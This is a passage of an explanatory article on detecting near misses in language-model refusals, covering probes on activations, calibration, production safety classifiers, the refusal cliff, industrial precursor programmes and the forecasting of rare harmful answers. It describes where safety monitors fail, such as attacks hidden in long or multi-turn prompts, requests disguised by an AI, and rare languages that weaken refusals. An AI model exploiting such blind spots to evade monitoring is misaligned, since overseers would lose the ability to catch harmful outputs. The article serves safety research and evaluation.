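The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, the false alarm rate is the share of answers for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and $z$ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent would give a $d'$ of about 2.56. Llama's $d'$ was 3.29, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, even though Llama's predictions were right much less often.

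Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.5 for GPT-5.2 and 21.6 for Llama. The study therefore proposes sending low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less than its top confidence rating in 14.6 percent of cases, and reviewing those would catch about two-thirds of its wrong predictions. Reviewing a similar share of GPT-5.2's cases would catch only about a fifth of its wrong predictions, because it made most of them with full confidence.

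A wrong prediction isn't the same as a near miss, though. If a model refuses a request 19 times in 20 and confidently predicts a refusal, it will usually be right, and the case will never reach a reviewer. Cases where the model predicted it would answer a harmful request and then refused are more interesting. Across all requests, GPT-5.2 refused 55 times after predicting that it would answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times. Some of those requests may have been harmless, and the study also counted partial refusals as refusals. When it counted only full refusals, prediction accuracy for the Claude models and GPT-5.2 fell by 15 to 32 percentage points.

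Asking the model for the probability that it will give a harmful answer would be more useful for detecting near misses than asking for a yes or no. A developer could then resample the same requests and check whether those with a predicted 5 percent chance of a harmful answer got one about 5 percent of the time.

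## What probes of internal activations show

Asking a model whether it will refuse only helps if its prediction is accurate. A probe instead estimates the outcome from the model's activations. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations while processing the text. A probe can give a score at every token, but the scores are hard to interpret.

### How a linear probe works

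A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h_1, \dots, h_d$ are the activations at one token in one layer, $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are the weights, and $b$ is the constant. If the probe is for refusal, $s$ is the refusal score.

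Real models have thousands of activations at each position, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose the weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, the constant is −0.3, and the request for a fraudulent bank email gives activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5:

$$z = 2.4 - 0.4 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 1.4, \qquad s = 0.80$$

A second request, with activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, gives $z = -0.2$ and a score of 0.45.

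To find the probe's weights, a researcher records activations from known refusals and known answers. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, then adjusts those weights so that refusals score close to 1 and answers close to 0, without changing the model itself.

Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself, which would reveal little about the model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. It proves that, under certain conditions, two models that always give the same output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift them. Any linear probe for one model then has an exact counterpart for the other.

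Linear probes also can't detect changes along some directions, which Lee and Kondor describe as invisible to the probe. In the example, raising the first activation by 1 adds 1.2 to the score and raising the third by 2 subtracts 1.2, so the score stays at 0.80. If a change like that brought the model closer to answering, this probe would miss it.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A probe trained on requests labelled harmful or harmless is meant to detect harm, and one trained on responses labelled as refusals or answers is meant to detect refusal. But models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of labels largely agree, and a probe trained to detect one may detect the other instead.

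*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9 percent in six that are rare there, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. In those six languages they refused about 10 percent of harmless requests.

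Aziz and colleagues then checked whether the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for each kind of request in the ten common languages. A request's harm score is how far its activations lie along that direction. In most languages, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85, including some languages in which the model answered most of the harmful requests.

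The harm scores were lower overall in the rare languages, though. Suppose harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2 in English, and 5 and −1 in Yoruba. The gap is the same, but if the model tends to refuse only above 6, it will answer many harmful requests in Yoruba.

Aziz and colleagues changed the activations to test whether the direction affects refusal. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in the common languages to almost zero in one model and below 15 percent in the other two. Adding it restored many refusals in the rare languages, although the models still answered some requests. The activations had therefore often encoded that a request was harmful even when the model answered it.

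A developer who set a harm-score threshold in English could misjudge refusals in Yoruba. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. But a low harm score would not by itself make a Yoruba refusal a near miss. The study took one greedy response per request, so it didn't measure how often the model would answer a request it had refused.

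Probes can also detect a harmful answer that is already being generated. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained such a probe on the first few tokens of responses from seven models and got an AUC of at least 0.968 in each. The probe used a different direction from the one that controls refusal. A logged "probe score: 0.45" is therefore ambiguous unless the entry also records whether the probe was trained to detect harmful requests, upcoming refusals or harmful answers.

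### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the traces of reasoning models. They trained it on 256 examples, using last-layer activations at the final token, and it was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples.

In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The safer models Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

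Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. But in the probe's training data, all the refusals came from harmful requests and all the normal answers came from ordinary chat, so the probe may have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. The plateau would then mean only that the model had recognised the harm, as in the Yoruba example.

An experiment on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, gives stronger evidence that something at the end of the trace affects the outcome. A few heads pushed the refusal score down at the cliff, and switching off about 3 percent of heads cut the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. This shows that the heads affect whether the model gives a harmful answer, even if the score measures something other than refusal.

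Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose safety training examples. They subtracted the final score from the plateau score, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 counts as 0.7, and kept the 700 examples with the largest drops. The table shows how often the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models gave harmful answers on two sets of requests.

| Training | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
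|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All examples, about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the selected share as 1.7 percent, while its introduction gives 1.3 percent. The abstract is about right, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75 percent. The 700 selected examples produced most of the improvement, but no baseline used 700 randomly chosen examples, so it isn't clear how much using the cliff to choose them helped.

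A drop in the refusal score that doesn't lead to a harmful answer might mark a near miss by process. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.55 at the end of one trace and stays at 0.9 in another, and the model refuses both times. A tester could sample 100 new answers from the end of each trace. If the first trace gave ten harmful answers and the second none, the drop would be a useful sign. If neither gave any, the drop might reflect only the closing marker. Yin and colleagues used the cliff to explain harmful answers and choose training data, but did not test whether it measures how close a refusal came to failing.

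### Probes compared with text monitors

Reading a model's activations can work better than reading its reasoning trace. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from each trace whether the final answer would be safe. They cut each trace off after every sentence and generated an answer from each partial trace. Their probe used the last-layer activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

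The table compares the probe with the best of several text monitors, including GPT-4.1-nano and classifiers trained to detect harmful text. The F1 scores measure how well each monitor identified the safe answers.

| Model | Requests | Probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongREJECT | 69.1 | 52.1 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 |
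| s1.1-32B | StrongREJECT | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongREJECT | 56.3 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongREJECT | 58.0 | 52.4 |

The probe's often-quoted lead of about 70 to 50 comes from s1.1-7B. The lead was smaller in the distilled Llama model, where a text classifier beat the probe on a second measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The probe also beat seven computer science graduate students, but that comparison used only 60 traces. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. From their interviews, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant features such as trace length.

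For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 score was about 50 before the model wrote any reasoning and rose to between 75 and 80 by the end of the trace. The probe therefore performed about as well with the request alone as text monitors did with the whole trace. Chan and colleagues suggest that reliable prediction takes about half the trace.

These results don't carry over directly to near misses. The models had no extra safety training after learning to reason, and up to three-quarters of the examples were unsafe. A developer looking for near misses usually has a model that nearly always refuses. Each label also came from a single answer. If a trace leads to a harmful answer 40 percent of the time, even a perfect probe that predicts the more likely outcome will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

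In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used a probe to estimate the chance of a harmful response at every token of seven models' reasoning. They call the resulting curve a probe trajectory. Scores based on one token at a time moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. Combining activations from all the tokens so far made the curve much steadier. It also raised the average AUC from 0.720 to 0.925 when they kept the highest values, and to 0.913 when they took averages.

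A drop from 0.9 to 0.55 in a single refusal could be noise if the score depends on one token. A pattern that recurs across many requests, such as the refusal cliff, is better evidence.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on features of the curve, such as its trend, its peaks and its final level. They tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe had an AUC below 0.70, using the curve's features raised the AUC by 0.217 on average. They helped much less where the probe was already good. Each method caught about 40 percent of the cases in which the trace and the response disagreed about harm, with false alarms on 5 percent of other cases.

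The most useful features for predicting harmful responses described where the curve ended, not how much it moved along the way. This is a reason for caution in treating a curve that rises towards harm and falls again before a refusal as a sign of a near miss by process.

### Probes in products

Companies already use probes to find harmful exchanges, mostly because probes take little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model, even one with only 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

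Anthropic's system is a cascade, in which a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe scores each token as the model writes, and the system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray spike doesn't stop a response. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines the two classifiers' raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

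If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier −3.0, the total is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. The full system used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier system that ran one large classifier on everything. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

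At these rates, the probe sends about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the full system blocks 500. The system therefore allows about 99 percent of the exchanges the probe flags, so a log of every high probe score would contain mostly harmless exchanges. The 0.05 percent is the share of exchanges blocked, and it can't be read as an error rate because some blocks may have been correct and the traffic had no labels to show what the system missed.

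Google reported more detailed error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed Google's use of probes in Gemini products. The table compares a plain linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the requests.

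| Type of input | Plain linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Prompts that an AI model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
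| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The plain probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each score −1. The average is still about −1, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, here 10. This can raise false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce one high score. A related design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens gave false alarms on 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

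Google's cascade uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends inputs with scores in between to a language model. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Kramár and colleagues' probe estimates whether a request is an attack, so an in-between score does not mean that the model nearly gave a harmful answer. The probe can give such a score to a request that the model would always refuse. A developer could still use the same arrangement to find near misses, with a refusal probe selecting which refusals to resample. The developer should also resample some other refusals at random, to find near misses that the probe did not select.

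### Turning a score into a probability

A probe's refusal score always falls between 0 and 1, but it depends on how the researcher trained the probe, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the model has a 20 percent chance of answering. For example, *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies probes for mistakes in reasoning, notes that researchers often give extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, which shifts all the scores. The scores are then no longer probabilities, but their ranking can still be useful.

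The error in a probe's scores can be large. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predict whether medical statements are correct. Their scores differed from the actual share of correct statements by 0.341 on average. Platt scaling, a standard correction, reduced the average difference to 0.135, which is still too large for precise estimates.

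To calibrate a refusal probe, a developer could take several thousand harmful requests, record each one's score and resample the responses to estimate each compliance probability. Platt scaling then fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, that convert the probe's raw score into a probability of a harmful answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + c)}}$$

Suppose the best fit is $a = -2$ and $c = -3$. The two requests in the first example then come out as follows.

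| Raw score $z$ | Refusal score | Calibrated chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.3% |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 6.9% |

Even the request with a score below 0.5 would rarely get a harmful answer. The developer should then check the formula on requests not used to fit it.

The meaning of a score also depends on when the tester takes it. A score taken before the response begins can predict how likely the model is to comply with the request. If the tester takes the score partway through a trace, they need to resample from that point. A score taken at the end of a finished refusal may show only that the model has refused.

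In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of resampling to train a risk estimator. They stopped responses after a few tokens, sampled 16 continuations from each stopping point, and trained the estimator to predict the share that a judge called unsafe. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on one set of requests, ten tokens into the response. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and measured risk within bands, and squared error is the average squared gap for individual cases.

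| Method | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| Activations, trained on resampled risk | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Token probabilities, trained on resampled risk | 0.025 | 0.014 |

The ordinary probe was badly miscalibrated. It also differed from the other two methods in design, so training on resampled risk may not explain the whole improvement. The second method was right on average but much less accurate on individual cases. A method can have zero calibration error and still be useless for finding near misses. For example, if the model always answers one request in ten and never answers the rest, predicting a 10 percent risk for every request is correct on average but doesn't identify which ones it answers.

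Huang and colleagues' method is also too imprecise to measure the risk of rare harmful answers. Even if all 16 continuations are safe, the true risk could be as high as 17 percent. Their judge wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of safe responses in a test, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could appear to have a risk of about 6 percent. Calibrating a probe for risks of one in 10,000 would take far more samples and a much more accurate judge.

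*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* made a simpler comparison between internal signals and repeated sampling. It sorted questions about dangerous subjects into three broad groups by how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused them, then converted the activations at each layer into the probability of a refusal word. From about the eleventh layer, that probability was clearly higher for questions the models usually refused than for those they never refused. This supports using internal signals to rank requests by how likely a model is to refuse them, but three groups are too few to estimate that likelihood from the signal.

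### New kinds of input and shallow cues

A calibrated probe can still fail on requests unlike those in its training data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests from a set not used for training. Logistic regression probes for three models caught between 35 and 47 of them. A probe calibrated on English questions could give wrong scores on long documents or Yoruba text without any obvious warning.

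Updating the model can cause the same problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe's weights fit the activations of one version of the model. Lee and Kondor transferred safety probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labelled Mistral examples, but the transfer had gaps in coverage. After an update, a developer should at least resample some requests and check that the old scores still mean the same thing.

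A probe may also rely on a shallow cue, such as the topic. If a model usually refuses questions about weapons and answers questions about cooking, a probe that only detects whether a question is about weapons will predict refusals well. But it would not show which weapons requests the model came close to answering.

Comparing responses to the same request removes the topic as a cue. Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity theft request is a good test case because its five traces divide clearly into refusals and answers. A probe that detects only the topic should give all five similar scores. If a probe's scores separate refusals from answers across many such requests, it has detected something about the individual traces.

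A probe can pass this test even if the signal it uses doesn't cause the outcome. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect factual errors in seven models, but changing the activations along the probes' directions didn't correct the errors in any of them. A signal that accompanies refusals without causing them may stop predicting them when the inputs or the model change. In all but the smallest models, the probability a model assigned to its own output detected errors at least about as well as the probe did. A developer should therefore check that a refusal probe predicts resampled outcomes better than token scores do, since token scores take almost no extra computation.

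## Whether near misses predict later failures

However accurately a developer measures how close a refusal came to failing, the measurement works as a warning only if close refusals tend to come before harmful answers. The early-warning argument for tracking near misses has four premises:

1. Near misses have the same causes as failures.
2. Near misses are more common, so they turn up sooner.
3. Developers can measure them without much bias.
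4. Someone acts on the warning.

The premise that near misses are more frequent than harmful answers is the easiest to satisfy, but it isn't enough to show that one predicts the other. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one response out of 10,000, and leans towards answering before it refuses in one out of 50. After 500 responses, a developer would expect about ten of these refusals and probably no harmful answers. If the leaning and the harmful answers have the same cause, the developer has an early warning and some time to act on it. Otherwise, the developer could remove every sign of leaning without changing the rate of harmful answers.

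### Heinrich's ratio

Industrial safety experts have argued over the same premises for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce serious ones at about the same rate.

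The safety consultant Fred Manuele, one of Heinrich's best-known critics, objected that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's accident records are lost and his description of them changed between editions of his book. Manuele also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. For example, a warehouse can halve its cuts and bruises without making a forklift collision less likely. Manuele pointed to insurance data in which small claims had fallen much faster than large ones.

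Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, and the idea is more plausible in that narrower form. If people keep slipping on the same oily step, one of them may eventually break a hip. It is a mistake to add up different kinds of accidents and expect the total to predict the worst kind.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with refusals. Larsen's results suggest that copyright requests might account for many of the near misses in a log. If they do, making those refusals consistent would shorten the log a lot, but there is no reason to think it would make the model handle self-harm requests more safely.

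### Ranking near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for near misses that could have led to damage to a reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. An expert review had recommended such a programme the year before.

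The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recognised the problem in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

The programme does more than count such events. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains, analysts rank each one by the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong, or by how much a fault raised that probability. Suppose one of a plant's two backup generators is broken for three months. For the core to overheat, the plant would have to lose outside power during those months, the other generator would have to fail, and the crew would have to fail to restore power in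 time. With invented probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, the chance is

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00001$$

If the first generator had been working, it would also have had to fail. The chance of that is another 1 in 50, which lowers the probability to 0.0000002. The fault therefore raised the probability by 0.0000098, or about one in 100,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a fault as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. It calls a precursor "important" if the increase is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000. Sudden events, such as an automatic shutdown, sometimes have to meet a higher threshold that depends on the plant.

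In the year covered by the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports, and a first screening ruled out 141 of them. Analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth.

Dramatic events did not always qualify. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant burned for 41 minutes and shut down the reactor, but the calculated chance of core damage was 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million. A failed ventilation controller in a generator room at the Catawba plant qualified because the fault had lasted 274 days.

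Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk, so each carried, on average, about 67 times as much risk as one of the others. A plant operator who judged progress by the number of precursors could prevent a dozen small ones and hardly reduce the total risk.

A developer faces the same problem, because a log might contain thousands of refusals that came somewhat close to a mildly harmful answer and two that came very close to a dangerous one. Unlike the NRC, the developer can resample a response from the point where it nearly went wrong and count how many of the continuations are harmful. The NRC's analysts can't rerun a power plant from the moment a valve stuck, so they have to calculate what might have followed.

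The nuclear programme is less useful for judging whether precursors predict accidents. No US commercial reactor has had a core melt since 1979, so engineers can't check the calculated probabilities against later accidents. The accuracy of those probabilities is limited by how well the engineers understand the ways a plant can fail.

### When near misses reassure people

People may fail to act on a near miss even when it has the same cause as later failures and is measured correctly. Pieces of insulating foam struck the US space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew.

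Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that organisations often fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, two groups of people had to decide whether a simulated Mars rover should keep driving when a dust storm threatened. According to the published study materials, both groups saw data on failures, but only one also read about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

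People could reasonably feel somewhat safer after a near miss if surviving it were new evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. They argue that near misses lower the felt risk even when people have no reason to change their calculation.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened.

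The same effect could easily arise with refusals. "The model refused 9,999 times out of 10,000" and "a million such requests would get about 100 harmful answers" describe the same result, but the first sounds like a success. These experiments did not involve AI developers, who may respond differently, but the effect is a reason to state the expected number of harmful answers in log entries.

### Forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000

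The most direct test of the early-warning argument for language models is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at Anthropic. The team examined whether a small test can show how risky the worst request will be once a model receives far more requests. They measured the compliance probability of each request in the test and studied how the highest value grows with the number of requests.

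Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It converts each compliance probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The method assumes that the highest score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In symbols, if $\psi(n)$ is the score that only one request in $n$ reaches, then

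$$\psi(n) = c + d \log n$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $c$ and $d$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of requests they expect in use and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the highest compliance probability is $10^{-5}$ and the tenth highest is $10^{-6}$. One request in 100 therefore reaches $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-5}$. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and a straight line in $\psi$ means that it keeps shrinking by a sixth with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

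| Number of requests | Size of exponent | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |

In this invented case, the riskiest of 100,000 requests would be about 34 times as likely to get a harmful answer as the riskiest request in the test. The developer could make that forecast without seeing any harmful answers, if token probabilities or another method gave accurate estimates of the small probabilities.

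Statistical theory gives some support for the straight line. The highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and one of those patterns produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose that pattern partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main justification for their choice would be accurate forecasts.

The researchers had a model without safety restrictions write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small groups of these requests as tests and larger, separate groups to represent real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

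When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled.

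Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe enough to release. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method does worse because it draws mostly on typical requests, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token scores. Angell and colleagues point out that this is only a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because the same information can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 sampled responses per request. They counted a response as harmful if it contained a key term, a crude test that could also count a refusal containing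 the term. The average error in this experiment was a factor of only about 1.5.

These results support the premise that near misses and failures share causes, at least for failures that happen by chance. The requests that a model almost always refuses and those it answers more readily seem to lie on one smooth curve, so we can learn about the second group from the first. However, the forecasts apply to a whole set of requests and do not identify which request will fail.

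### Finding the requests most likely to fail

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) try to identify individual requests that are hidden failures. They sent 5,694 requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, to two small models. They collected five responses to each request in one run and 150 in a separate run. A hidden failure is a request with no unsafe response among the five and at least one among the 150.

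| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top tenth of the ranking | 40.8% | 7.1% |

The short run measured the overall rate of unsafe responses almost perfectly but missed many of the requests that could produce them. We would expect this by chance, since a request that fails 2 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of passing five times in a row and a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 150 tries.

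The ranking in the last row comes from a classifier trained on the five-response results to predict failures from the text of each request alone. It was never trained on requests with the same intent as the ones it ranked. Hidden failures were 2.5 times as common in its top tenth as in a random sample for Qwen, and 1.9 times as common for Gemma. For Qwen, in-depth testing of the top tenth (493 requests) would reveal 201 hidden failures, compared with about 79 for 493 requests chosen at random.

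Ranking requests by their similarity to others that had already failed is a much simpler rule, and it did nearly as well, with 2.4 times the chance rate for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma. Requests that resemble a known failure are therefore more likely to fail, which is further evidence of common causes. For a developer who finds one near miss, resampling the requests most like it is an easy next step.

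About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were still outside the top tenth of the ranking. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not show that a request is safe. Another weakness is their judge, which agreed with a person on 80 percent of 200 responses. The person disagreed with about one in five of its failure labels. Since the same judge labelled both runs, the ranking may partly identify requests that the judge tends to mislabel.

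A second test, on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, found too few hidden failures to support a firm conclusion. With a safety instruction in place, 309 requests passed the first five tries, and only two of those failed in the next 20. Broadwater and Broadwater also did not try ranking requests by token scores or activations. That comparison would show whether a refusal margin predicts hidden failures better than the request's topic does.

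### Replaying real conversations before a release

Test requests may differ from what users ask, which would bias any warning based on them, however carefully the developer measures it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues found that their estimates of how often models produce runaway or repetitive text varied substantially with the set of prompts. They caution against reading these estimates as rates in real use.

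*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on real ChatGPT conversations instead of invented requests. The researchers take conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. A judge model labels the responses using 20 categories of bad behaviour, and the share in each category is the forecast of how often the new model will behave that way after release. Once the model is released, the same judge labels its real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

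The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the results until the next day. The table gives some of the revised forecasts as responses per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
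|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for a baseline. That is 12 and 7 correct out of 13, combining three releases and counting only categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of the 13 changes were for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the baseline got two. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the baseline 16.

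The baseline consists of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, and a log of near misses would be a similar collection of difficult cases. None of the models failed on the baseline's extremism prompts, so this test could not detect that the real failure rate had risen more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Prompts that caused trouble before can be useful for finding faults, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model is worse overall also needs a random sample of ordinary conversations.

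Deployment Simulation did not clearly beat a second baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

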